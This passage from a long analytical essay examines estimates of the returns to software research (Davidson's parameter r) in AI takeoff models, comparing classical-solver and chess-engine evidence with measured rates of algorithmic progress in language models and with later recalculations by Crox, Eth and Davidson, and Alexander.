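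Davidson's full model includes such limits by lowering r as algorithms improve. Each order of magnitude of improvement lowers r by the same amount, until it reaches zero at the limit of efficiency. Starting from the central value of 1.25, r drops to the threshold of 1 after software has covered only a fifth of the distance to the limit, measured in orders of magnitude, which leaves little room for software to accelerate on its own. Starting from 2.5, r stays above 1 for three fifths of the distance.

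Hardware research also has a feedback loop, and its measured return is much higher. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending has recently doubled FLOP per dollar about five times. But the time it takes to manufacture new chips slows this loop.

### Classical algorithms in the appendix

Grace's survey does appear later in the *Takeoff speeds report*, in an appendix on how likely a software-only singularity is. There Davidson estimates r from several sources and asks whether it would still be above 1 when AGI arrives. Two of the sources cover mainly classical algorithms, but he uses them as rough checks and leaves the central value at 1.25.

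He begins with image classifiers again, this time using the computation needed to run them, and gets an r of 2.9. He lowers this to 2.2 because research on this test may have grown faster than computer vision in general. He cuts r by another quarter because researchers before 2012 had little reason to save computation, so some of the early gains may have been a one-off. Finally, he guesses that r will fall by a third before AGI as algorithms approach their limits, which leaves 1.1. A 2022 paper by Thompson and colleagues on the computational limits of deep learning suggests faster progress, equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power every three years. That rate gives an r of 4, or 1.5 after the same reductions.

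Davidson first estimated r for classical algorithms from Sherry and Thompson's textbook sample. He divided its median improvement on inputs of a billion items, an instantaneous rate of 25 percent a year, by a guess that research had grown at 10 percent a year. This gives an r of 2.5, or about 1.6 after he allows for r falling before AGI. On inputs of a million items, the adjusted value is 0.9, which is below the threshold. He knew of no principled way to choose the input size, though he thought one above a billion would be right for AI systems.

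The assumed growth of research is just as uncertain. In Davidson's data, software investment grows by 6 to 14 percent a year. For inputs of a billion items, the adjusted value is about 2.8 at 6 percent growth and about 1.2 at 14 percent.

Davidson's most optimistic estimate of the return on software research comes from Grace's survey. He takes from it that software and hardware each account for about half of all progress in many areas, which is the top of her range. In what he calls an "extremely hacky" calculation, he assumes that research on software grew as fast as research on hardware. The two kinds of research would then have the same return. For hardware since 1970, that return is about 7, because FLOP per dollar grew at 53 percent a year while cumulative research grew at about 8 percent.

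Written out in full, the conversion from a gain ratio is:

**software r = gain ratio × hardware r × (growth of hardware research ÷ growth of software research)**

With equal research growth, Grace's full range of 0.5 to 1 gives an r between about 3.3 and 6.7. If software research grew at 10 percent a year, as Davidson assumed for the textbook algorithms, the range is about 2.7 to 5.3. At the 20 percent he used for computer vision, it is 1.3 to 2.7. The survey measured none of these research growth rates, so the estimated return depends mostly on a growth rate that Davidson had to assume.

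| Evidence | First estimate of r | After Davidson's reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, running cost | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Image models, Thompson and colleagues | 4 | 1.5 |
| Textbook algorithms, a billion items | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Textbook algorithms, a million items | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Grace's survey | about 7 | about 2.5 |

Davidson uses Grace's survey as evidence about new capabilities, rather than about running existing ones with less computation, because he believed that the improved algorithms often used at least as much computation as their predecessors. That fits the chess and Go programs but fits the SAT and MIP solvers poorly, since their running times measure savings directly. Davidson also warns that returns on research into new capabilities may depend on growing computation, which a fixed stock of chips would not provide.

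Davidson's case for a software-only singularity depends on new capabilities. When he counted only cheaper ways to run existing AI, he thought r was about as likely to be above 1 as below it. Adding capability improvements raised his probability of a singularity to about 85 percent. To support the increase, he cited Grace's survey, OpenAI's argument that a new capability can represent a large hidden gain in efficiency, and Yudkowsky's argument that human evolution shows high returns to better algorithms near the human level. He then lowered the probability to about 65 percent because of possible bottlenecks, including a shortage of computation. If a singularity did occur, he expected software to improve by two or three orders of magnitude before progress began to slow.

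This appendix is hard to reconcile with the value of 1.25 in the main model. Its reductions do not include Cotra's halving, which accounts for the whole difference between 2.5 and 1.25 in the main derivation. If r starts at 1.25 and falls by the third that Davidson expects before AGI, it ends at about 0.8, which implies no software-only singularity. A reader who takes the central value literally will therefore reach a different conclusion from the one Davidson considered more likely.

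### How far the results depend on r

Davidson reports that using 2.5 instead of 1.25 brings AGI forward by about three years and makes takeoff faster. To represent his uncertainty, he used Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with randomly drawn parameter values. The range for r was 0.8 to 5, which extends much further above the central value than below it and includes the unadjusted estimate for image classifiers.

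The starting rate of algorithmic progress has no equivalent range because the model calculates it from r and the growth of research. Doubling either one doubles the long-run rate as long as people do the research. The closest test of the starting rate alone is the gap calculation above, where shortening the halving time from 30 months to 16 saves two and a half years.

Open Philanthropy's summary gives a median takeoff time of 2.9 years in the simulation, with a tenth of runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's framework with the same training requirements. The summary attributes the difference to higher maximum spending, research by AI, and the possibility of using large amounts of computation to run less capable systems. The halving time can't explain the difference, since the two models begin with almost the same algorithmic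 rate.

With Davidson's best-guess inputs, removing automation from the model lengthens takeoff from about five years to about 12 according to the summary, or 14 according to an appendix of the full report. In the appendix's other scenarios, removing it lengthens takeoff by a factor of 1.7 to 4.5. These figures include AI's effects on hardware and the wider economy, so r is responsible for only part of the change. Davidson ranks the training requirement for AGI and the size of the FLOP gap as the most important uncertain inputs to takeoff speed.

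Davidson's later descriptions of past progress are also hard to reconcile with the central value of r. An r of 1.25 and research growth of 20 percent a year imply that efficiency doubles every 33 months. Yet the Open Philanthropy summary describes software as already doubling roughly once a year when it explains why superintelligence might follow AGI within a year. The slides for a talk on the model, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, credit Epoch with an estimate that algorithms had reduced compute requirements by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year over the previous decade, which means efficiency doubled every nine months.

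Dividing the rate in the slides by 20 percent research growth gives an r of about 4.6, or 2.3 after Cotra's halving. Both values are within the Monte Carlo range, but even the lower one is almost twice the central value. The slides note that progress towards AGI might differ from past progress, which was also the reason for the halving. They nevertheless assume that AI will speed up research while it crosses the gap, so that algorithms contribute about 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, twice the historical rate.

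Published criticism has focused on the low starting rate. John Crox's recalculation changed several growth rates at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of r. Yudkowsky's earlier objection concerns the model's structure. He and Hanson both suspected that better hardware makes better algorithms possible. If so, some of the historical progress that Davidson attributes to researchers came from their growing supply of computation, and the measured r would be too high for research on a fixed stock of chips.

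Davidson took this problem seriously but did not settle it. The *Takeoff speeds report* says in one passage that the full model reserves a constant share of software research tasks for physical computation, but a footnote in the same section says that the simulation leaves out bottlenecks from computational experiments. On the other hand, Davidson thought that each increase in available computation might open up a new set of easy improvements. The first doublings after AGI would then take much less work than his model assumes, and several could follow quickly even with r below 1.

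## Classical solvers as evidence on returns to software research

Davidson had to guess how fast research on classical algorithms had grown, so the accuracy of his classical estimates of r, the return on that research, depended on that guess. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) of Epoch AI collected data on research effort as well as results. They estimated r for three mainly classical domains (the Stockfish chess engine, SAT solving and linear programming) and for two branches of machine learning. Davidson's main derivation had already used researcher counts from Besiroglu's dissertation.

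A gain ratio can't replace r because it doesn't account for research effort. Suppose algorithms in two fields have both doubled in efficiency every two years, as fast as hardware, so each field has a gain ratio of 1. If research effort grew at 5 percent a year in the first field and 35 percent in the second, r is about 7 in the first and 1 in the second. Grace's survey provides data only on efficiency gains, not on research effort.

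### From chess ratings to an estimate of r

Stockfish is an open-source chess program that its developers have updated frequently since 2013. Erdil and colleagues collected 255 data points on its Elo rating from its public records. They converted these ratings into compute savings using the project's own figures for how much a faster machine helps, treating each doubling of speed as equivalent to 99 Elo points.

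For research input, they counted the tests completed each day on Fishtest, the distributed platform where the project tries out changes that developers propose. They then fitted an equation from growth economics:

**growth rate of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−β) × (research input)^λ**

Here θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more research happens at once, and β measures how much harder further progress becomes as efficiency rises. The return r is λ ÷ β. Davidson's formula is the special case in which λ is 1, so doubling the research done at a given moment doubles the pace of progress.

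Real progress is irregular, so Erdil and colleagues added random variation to the equation, including occasional large jumps. Stockfish made such a jump in 2020, when its developers began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. The researchers looked for the values of λ and β that made the recorded history most probable, then repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data to see how much the estimates varied.

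The best fit has λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. Doubling the number of tests therefore speeds up progress by 31 percent, while each doubling of efficiency slows it by 28 percent if the number of tests stays the same. This gives an r of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15, or a 90 percent interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.1.

Davidson's simpler method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 percent a year and testing grew 23 percent, so this method gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The method works well when both quantities have grown steadily for long enough that the pace of progress has settled. Under the fitted values, 23 percent annual growth in testing would sustain only about 19 percent annual growth in efficiency in the long run. According to the fitted model, Stockfish improved much faster than that because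 progress was easier at its lower starting efficiency. The simple method counts those easy gains as a return on growing research, which raises its estimate of r.

r alone doesn't determine how quickly fully automated research would slow down on a fixed stock of chips. With the exponents fitted to Stockfish, each doubling of efficiency would take 6 percent longer than the last. In Davidson's version of the equation, the same r would make each doubling take 16 percent longer. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings would take about 13 months with the Stockfish exponents and 21 months with Davidson's equation. A takeoff model that takes only r from the chess data therefore loses information about the rate of slowdown.

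The estimate also depends on how Elo points are converted into computation, a problem Grace faced with chess ratings too. If doubling a program's speed adds fewer Elo points, the same rating gains represent a larger reduction in computation, and r rises in proportion. At 60 points per doubling, the figure from the chess forums in Grace's survey, Stockfish's r would be about 1.4 instead of 0.8. It exceeds 1 if a doubling adds less than about 82 points. The project's own figure is probably better for this program than an old forum estimate, though a single conversion factor can't capture how the effect of extra computation changes with a program's strength.

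### What a count of tests leaves out

The data should at least show that the chosen input affects progress before anyone relies on an estimate of r. The Stockfish data do show this, though not overwhelmingly. Erdil and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that testing has no effect, with a p-value of about 0.004. They also fitted versions of the model with and without an effect of testing to the first 80 percent of the record, then used them to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the version with the effect as under the version without it.

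Their attempt to do the same for productivity across the US economy shows how easily such a test can fail. They had 66 years of observations, but productivity and the number of researchers had risen so closely together, with a correlation of 0.974, that the data were only about as informative about λ and β separately as three independent observations. They could not rule out that research input had no effect. The ratio r is easier to estimate than either exponent, but only if one already assumes that research input matters. Most records of software progress have the same weakness, since efficiency and research effort both tend to grow steadily.

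Even a strong statistical relationship between effort and results could mislead, because promising results may lead developers to run more tests. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that changes effort without otherwise affecting results, but Erdil and colleagues found nothing suitable.

It is also unclear whose work to count. Erdil and colleagues could have counted only people working on leading chess engines, or everyone in the world working on programs that play games. A narrow count of a new field often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, which lowers the estimated r. A narrow count also misses ideas from outside. The neural network that Stockfish adopted in 2020 presumably drew on machine learning research that isn't in Fishtest's records.

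The Stockfish estimate uses tests as the research input. Tests require computers as well as people's ideas, so the estimate measures the return on experiments at least as much as the return on researchers. Using it to predict a software-only singularity assumes that more AI researchers would mean proportionally more tests, even though tests also need chips.

### Solvers and machine learning compared

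The other four domains have no detailed record. For each, Erdil and colleagues had an average rate of improvement over a period of years and a count of the people who had published on the subject, taken from OpenAlex, a database of academic papers. This gave them one data point per domain, too few to fit the equation directly.

They instead used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using data. Their starting assumptions put the middle of the range for r at 1, with a 90 percent interval from 0.03 to 37.5. The single observation narrowed that range considerably, but the results still depend on those assumptions and on the equation being right, which one observation can't test.

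The table gives their estimates. The interval for Stockfish is calculated from its standard error, and the growth of research in the other domains from their published figures.

| Domain | Period | Growth of efficiency per year | Growth of research per year | r by simple division | Estimated r (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | 55% | 23% | 2.4 | 0.8 (0.6–1.1) |
| SAT solving | 1997–2018 | 35% | 8% | 4.2 | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
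| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 11% | 7% | 1.5 | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 92% | 64% | 1.45 | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 76% | 46% | 1.7 | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |

SAT solving has the highest return to research, although its efficiency grew less than half as fast as computer vision's. The number of computer vision researchers grew very rapidly after 2012, while the SAT community grew slowly, so each doubling of SAT research appears to have produced a larger efficiency gain. A forecaster who compared only halving times would rank computer vision above SAT solving.

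The SAT figure is much weaker than its interval suggests, because nobody measured the 35 percent directly. Erdil and colleagues derived it from the experiment by Fichte and colleagues, in which algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. They in effect treated the two gains as equal and assumed, following a version of Moore's law, that hardware efficiency doubles every two years. Davidson had used much the same method to convert Grace's range into a rate of progress.

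But the newer of the two computers in that experiment had less than six times the clock speed of the older one, which is growth of about 9 percent a year. With that rate in place of Moore's law, simple division gives an r of about 1 instead of 4.2. If hardware had become 20 times faster in 19 years, as Koch and colleagues found for optimisation solvers, r would be about 1.9. The hardware assumption alone can therefore move SAT solving from the top of the table to near the threshold. The value of r could also be higher, because the conclusion was that algorithms contributed "at least" as much as hardware.

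For linear programming, the choice of period matters more. The 11 percent comes from the ninefold gain that Koch and colleagues measured over about two decades. Bixby's earlier chart shows a 3,300-fold gain between 1988 and 2004. If research had grown at the same 7 percent a year in that period, r would have been about 7. The later tests probably understate progress, but the difference could also reflect diminishing returns in a field that had already used up its best ideas.

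Author counts are a poor measure of research effort in linear programming. Commercial developers such as Bixby's team did much of the work on the solvers, and they don't have to publish it. A database search for papers on linear programming presumably also finds many by people who only use it. Erdil and colleagues give no estimate for mixed integer programming, where commercial solvers improved much faster.

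The machine learning figures have the same problem. Erdil and colleagues counted researchers who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, a group that barely existed in 2012. Davidson's earlier, broader measure of computer vision research grew 20 percent a year over a similar period. Dividing Epoch's 92 percent by that rate gives an r of 4.6 instead of 1.45. Switching between these two measures of input changes r for computer vision by more than the difference in the table between computer vision and SAT solving.

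The chess result is another reason for caution. Stockfish is the only entry in the table with a detailed record, and the fuller analysis cut its simple estimate by about two thirds. The same cut would leave SAT solving at 1.4 and the other three domains at about 0.5 or 0.6. The correction may not apply elsewhere, and older fields have had more time to settle into a steady pace. Still, the estimates based on one observation are close to the results of simple division, and more data might have changed them substantially.

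### How Epoch and Forethought weighed the estimates

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the most weight to Stockfish because its data are the best. The Stockfish result is weak evidence against a software-only singularity if AI research resembles work on chess engines. The other four domains all have central estimates above 1, and Epoch AI considers it very plausible that returns to software research really are that high. It also says that none of these four results is statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with the SAT estimate, whose 90 percent interval lies entirely above 1. However, the hardware assumption behind the SAT estimate is a good reason not to give this discrepancy much weight.

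Epoch nonetheless concludes that the data don't provide strong evidence for a software-only singularity. One reason is that, as Hanson suggested in 2013, software and hardware may have improved at similar rates because better algorithms depend on better hardware. Davidson had based his most optimistic estimate of r on the similar rates in Grace's survey, so the same finding has been used both to support high estimates of returns and to question them.

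Davidson returned to the question in March 2025 in a paper for Forethought with Daniel Eth. Their leading estimate of r is Epoch's 1.4 for computer vision. They also report that a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch found r to be as high or higher for large language models. They list the values for chess, SAT solving, linear programming and reinforcement learning but consider them less relevant to advanced AI, because the first three don't typically use deep learning and the fourth concerns savings of data rather than computation. Epoch had trusted chess most because of the quality of its data, while Eth and Davidson preferred the domain closest to modern AI.

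Their description of the chess evidence is only partly right, because Stockfish was a conventional engine for most of the period but got its largest single gain from a neural network. Whether this makes the estimate more relevant to AI is debatable. The gain shows that a classical field benefited from machine learning, but it is weak evidence about the size of the returns to machine learning research itself.

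Eth and Davidson include one more estimate based mainly on classical algorithms. They take the median improvement in Sherry and Thompson's textbook sample, 28 percent a year on very large inputs, and divide it by the growth of the computing profession. Between 1970 and 2014, US employment in programming grew about twelvefold, bachelor's degrees in computer science 25-fold, and master's degrees 20-fold. They treat all three as growth of around 7 percent a year, which makes r about 4. In 2023 Davidson had got 2.5 from the same sample by guessing 10 percent for the denominator. The new denominator comes from data, but a count of programmers is a poor measure of research on textbook algorithms, and Eth and Davidson warn readers to take the result "with an especially large grain of salt".

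The adjustments that follow are bigger than most of the differences between domains. Eth and Davidson think r could be up to twice as high once they include improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning and software that helps the model use tools. New capabilities might double it again. In 2023 Davidson cited Grace's survey to support a higher return for capabilities, but here the increase is a judgement about AI. Their best guess for r is then 1 to 4. They halve both ends, to 0.5 and 2, because a fixed stock of chips would limit experiments. The middle of that final range on a logarithmic scale is 1. If hardware stays constant and people don't intervene, they put the probability of a software intelligence explosion between 30 and 60 percent.

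The paper also weakens Davidson's earlier calculation, which used Grace's survey and a return on hardware research of about 7. Eth and Davidson now say that this return may be too high, because it includes savings that came from larger factories and more experienced workers rather than from research. Any overestimate of the hardware return directly inflates an estimate of r derived from a gain ratio.

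Eth and Davidson calculate that even with an r of 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold within a year before slowing further, if the first doubling took one month. A value like Stockfish's would therefore rule out sustained acceleration but still allow a year of very fast progress.

### Fixed hardware and the cost of experiments

The threshold of 1 applies to the compute needed to run AI researchers, because if each needs less, more can run on the same chips. The records for SAT solvers, linear programming solvers and Stockfish fit this threshold better than the machine learning data do, because they measure running time or its equivalent. Epoch AI's computer vision data measure the compute needed to train a system, and its reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs. Epoch cautions that the threshold doesn't apply exactly to either. Eth and Davidson respond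 that the compute needed to train and to run image classifiers fell at almost the same pace in OpenAI's measurements, so a return estimated from one may be a fair guide to the other.

Experiments on solvers can also directly separate the effects of software from those of hardware. Fichte and colleagues found that modern SAT solvers still did well on a computer from 1999. This is some evidence against the idea that better algorithms help only at larger scales, which Forethought raises as a reason returns might fall faster on fixed hardware. The result doesn't show whether anyone could have invented the modern solvers without modern machines to test them on.

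The comparison with AI research is weakest on testing. The SAT experiment used 200 problems with a limit of 15 minutes each, so testing one solver on all of them takes at most 50 hours on a single computer. Training a leading AI system occupies large data centres for months. If progress in AI depends on experiments of that size, a million extra researchers could spend most of their time waiting for chips, and a return measured among solver developers would be too high for AI research.

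Eth and Davidson give several reasons why the limit might be less severe. More efficient algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. And AI researchers with plenty of time to think could design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. But useful experiments may have to grow along with the systems they are meant to improve, which would use up some of the computation saved.

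Solver records also can't show the delay that retraining might cause, because a new solver is ready to use as soon as someone has written it, while a new AI system may need a long training run first. Eth and Davidson think retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one. If the first run took two months and each later run took three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. Using a separate model of Davidson's, they suggest that retraining could make the whole process up to three times as long.

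Some modellers have tried to represent individual experiments instead of summarising research in a single measure of returns. *Pseudocode for the model*, a rough and undated draft for a takeoff model, describes simulated research teams that choose from a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each experiment takes time to design, program, run and analyse, and each has an expected effect on algorithmic efficiency. Better AI shortens every stage except running the experiment. The draft has no parameter for r and uses no classical data. Its author set the constants so that a typical simulation without automation looked reasonably accurate, and was still considering whether to fit them to Epoch's measurements of AI.

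## The assumed rates compared with rates measured in machine learning

Cotra and Davidson needed a rate of algorithmic progress for advanced AI when hardly anyone had measured one. Researchers have since estimated the rate for language models from records of each model's training computation and performance. Their central estimates range from about twofold to twentyfold a year, and even the lowest is higher than the rate assumed in either forecast.

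### Assumed and measured rates

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. Most later estimates are higher. According to a review by Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues got a factor of about six in 2025, and Aaron Scher of MIRI got a median of sixteen the same year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used a different method in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) and got 3.5. The lowest figure, 2.23, comes from the small-scale experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

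In 2026, Epoch AI's reviewer published a personal best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. This is not necessarily Epoch AI's view. The figure includes post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant or a reasoning system.

| Source of the rate | Halving time (months) | Yearly factor | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
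| Cotra, three-year halving | 36 | 1.26 | 3 |
| Cotra, two-year halving | 24 | 1.41 | 6 |
| Image classifiers, Hernandez and Brown | 16 | 1.68 | 13 |
| MIP solvers, Hernandez and Brown | 13 | 1.90 | 25 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 10 | 2.23 | 55 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 7.6 | 3 | 240 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 6.6 | 3.5 | 530 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 4.6 | 6 | 7,800 |
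| Epoch AI's reviewer, best guess | 3.6 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Scher, median | 3 | 16 | 1,000,000 |

A forecaster in 2020 who used the MIP rate unadjusted would have expected a 25-fold gain by 2025. The slightly faster MIP rate in Grace's survey, a doubling every year, would have given a 32-fold gain. At threefold a year, the gain over the same period is about 240-fold. Even the fastest progress Grace found in a whole class of classical problems is slower than every central estimate for language models.

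Some evidence for faster rates was available in 2020. The neural translation result in Hernandez and Brown amounts to an almost fourfold improvement a year, although it covered only three years and one task.

The uncertainty in the machine learning measurements is much larger than the differences among the classical rates. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate has a 95 percent interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold, which includes the MIP rate. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, a little above his median, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. The evidence that language models have improved faster than MIP solvers is fairly strong, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

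### How researchers estimate the rates

Epoch AI describes two main methods. In the simpler one, a researcher picks a narrow band of capability, finds models that reached it with successively less training computation, and fits a line to the decline. Few models have both a known training cost and a comparable score, so each line may be fitted to only a handful of points. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating that to a full year gives a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold. Researchers can discard such outliers and use the median slope, but this does not make the other slopes precise.

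The second method fits an equation that relates capability to computation and date. Ho and colleagues' 2024 model assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has pointed out that this assumption could bias the result in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also do the largest training runs, the equation will count some of their software advantage as an effect of computation. If developers with little computation compensate with better methods, the equation will understate the effect of computation.

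Epoch AI says the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate. The instantaneous rate would then be 12 percent a year instead of 110, which is equivalent to a yearly factor of 1.13. Even Cotra's slowest halving time, three and a half years, implies faster progress than that.

Whitfill and colleagues used the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months. To separate algorithms from computation, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers had used much the same methods at every size. A 1 percent increase in training computation lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45 percent. If better algorithms act like extra computation,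 then:

**growth of algorithmic efficiency = growth of time horizon ÷ 0.45 − growth of training computation**

A seven-month doubling time is an instantaneous growth rate of 119 percent a year, which implies that effective compute grew at about 262 percent a year. If training computation grew fourfold a year, it accounted for 139 percentage points of that rate. The remaining 123 points imply that algorithms improved about 3.4-fold a year. The published calculation, which uses a matched set of models, gives 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.9 to 37.

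This estimate includes some gains from post-training and covers tasks with obvious economic value. Its weak point is the 0.45, which comes from only two families of models. A small error in that number changes the result a lot, because the calculation divides by it before subtracting the growth in computation. Algorithmic progress would be about fivefold a year at 0.40 and about 2.7-fold at 0.50.

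A direct comparison of two OpenAI models gives a similar range. The small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Epoch AI used the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much extra computation would have produced the same improvement, and got a rate of two- to fivefold a year.

Benchmarks may inflate all these estimates, because developers can train a model specifically for the tests and the improvement may not carry over to other work. Cotra gave a similar reason for choosing slower rates than the ones she had found. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks this problem calls for only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, since the models do generalise to some extent. The lack of public data on post-training costs is probably a larger problem. For instance, early reasoning models brought a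 roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some mathematics and science tests, which estimates for earlier stages of training don't fully capture.

### Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model

John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) is the recalculation that moved the estimated date of AGI to about 2030. Crox changed two things in the interactive version of Davidson's model, and only one was the growth of effective compute.

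For growth, Crox used Epoch's figures, in which training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithms add a threefold yearly gain. Effective compute then grows about twelvefold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original. Crox calls this five times faster, which is true of the yearly factors, but the time needed to cross a gap depends on the instantaneous growth rates. Those are 248 and 92 percent a year, so progress across the gap is about 2.7 times as fast.

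Crox's other change was to cut the training requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. He guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research and development, and estimated that they had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. In Davidson's model, going from 1 percent to 100 percent automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP, so Crox could work out roughly how much more full automation would need. He acknowledged that the 2.5 percent figure was hard to ground in data.

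| Settings | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The starting date of 2040 differs from the 2043 Open Philanthropy reported because 2043 was the median of many runs with randomly drawn parameters. The often-quoted 2030 is Crox's mean across a set of scenarios. His central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, his aggressive one in 2026 and his conservative one in 2035. Even in the conservative scenario, algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, a halving time of less than 21 months, which is shorter than any Cotra assumed.

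Algorithmic progress also affects the lower requirement. Crox started from the physical computation used for Llama 3.1, about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and converted it to 2022 terms by assuming threefold progress a year, which multiplied it by about 16. At 30 percent a year, the multiplier would have been about 2, and the requirement inferred from current systems would have been about eight times lower. A faster rate therefore raises the requirement in this step, although it brings the date forward overall.

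Crox kept r at 1.25 and raised the growth of research input to 2.4-fold a year so that Davidson's model would produce threefold progress a year (2.4^1.25 is about 3). If research input had grown only 1.2-fold a year, roughly the rate Davidson used, he would have needed an r of about 6. Both combinations reproduce the same past progress, but the higher r would make automated research accelerate much more sharply. Growth of 2.4-fold a year is also high for a count of researchers, since Whitfill and colleagues cite an Epoch figure of 1.6-fold a year for OpenAI's staff.

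The effect of algorithms alone is easier to see in Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude. With Cotra's growth rates for spending and chip prices in all three cases, crossing the gap takes 11 years if algorithmic progress halves the compute required every 30 months, about five and a half years if algorithms improve threefold a year, and a little over three years if they improve tenfold a year.

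### Alexander's account of the error

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, uses Crox's work to explain why Cotra's forecast was too late. He judges that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming 30 percent a year instead of 200 percent. He puts the measured growth of effective compute at 10.7-fold a year, combining 3.6-fold growth from computation with threefold growth from algorithms.

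Alexander then writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold growth in total. This appears to be a slip, because 3.6 is his figure for the measured growth of computation alone. Davidson reads Cotra's best guesses as adding up to an instantaneous rate of 84 percent, or about 2.3-fold a year, and Crox gives about 2.5-fold for Davidson's original model. The forecasts were further from the measurements than Alexander's comparison implies.

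Algorithms also account for less of the error than his summary suggests. The original settings listed in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* imply that the computation used in the largest training run grows about 1.9-fold a year and that software improves about 1.25-fold a year. Replacing these rates with fourfold and threefold raises the instantaneous growth rate by 75 percentage points for computation and 88 for algorithms. The algorithmic error is larger, but it makes up only slightly more than half of the total.

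Alexander argues that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found the simplest savings, and that progress at the frontier of AI is faster. This explains part of the underestimate. On the instantaneous scale, the image classifiers improved at 52 percent a year, Cotra's halving times imply an average of about 28 percent, and threefold a year is 110 percent. About 30 percent of the underestimate therefore arises because Cotra lengthened the halving times, and the rest because image classifiers improved more slowly than threefold a year.

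He also claims that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. This holds only if the correction also raises her limits on total progress. In the earlier example, the developer can afford her medium-horizon training run in 2043 under her halving time and limit. If algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020 without a limit, the date moves to 2032. With her 1,000-fold limit, the date stays at 2043 because algorithms reach the limit in 2026 and stop improving. At tenfold a year, they would have reached it in 2023.

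Another objection, made in *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, is that estimating the computation needed to train an AGI was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Crox's results give this some support, since lowering this requirement moved his date by eight years, while updating the growth rates moved it by five to six. But no one has trained an AGI, so the lower requirement is still a guess, whereas the growth rates describe past trends.

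### Better data counted as better algorithms

The measured rates include gains from better training data, which have no equivalent in the classical evidence. A language model can reach a given score with less computation when its developer chooses better text. SAT and MIP solvers of the kind Grace studied don't learn from training data, so a faster solution on the same machine must come from the program.

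A rate of tenfold a year would give a gain of almost a million-fold over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Epoch AI's reviewer finds it hard to see how the differences in their design could explain so much. DeepSeek-V3 has a more efficient structure and handles word order differently, but the two models are recognisably the same kind of system. Beren Millidge, whose argument Epoch AI finds the most persuasive, attributes most of the improvement to data. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now spend billions of dollars on text that they select, process and often generate with other models.

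Some of the largest savings come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the performance of BERT, an early language model from Google, with 3 percent of the training computation. The usual accounting gives a gain of more than thirtyfold only because it leaves out the computation used to train BERT.

Distillation lowers the cost of catching up with an existing model, but it doesn't make it possible to train a better one on the same budget. Cotra and Davidson needed to estimate the cost of training a system more capable than any in existence, which would have no stronger model to learn from. Rates based on how fast other developers catch up, such as Scher's, may therefore be too high for their models. In an online discussion of such estimates, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind considered 16- to 26-fold a reasonable, or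 perhaps slightly high, estimate of how much the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls each year. Distillation can't fully explain such rapid declines, though, because some researchers tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

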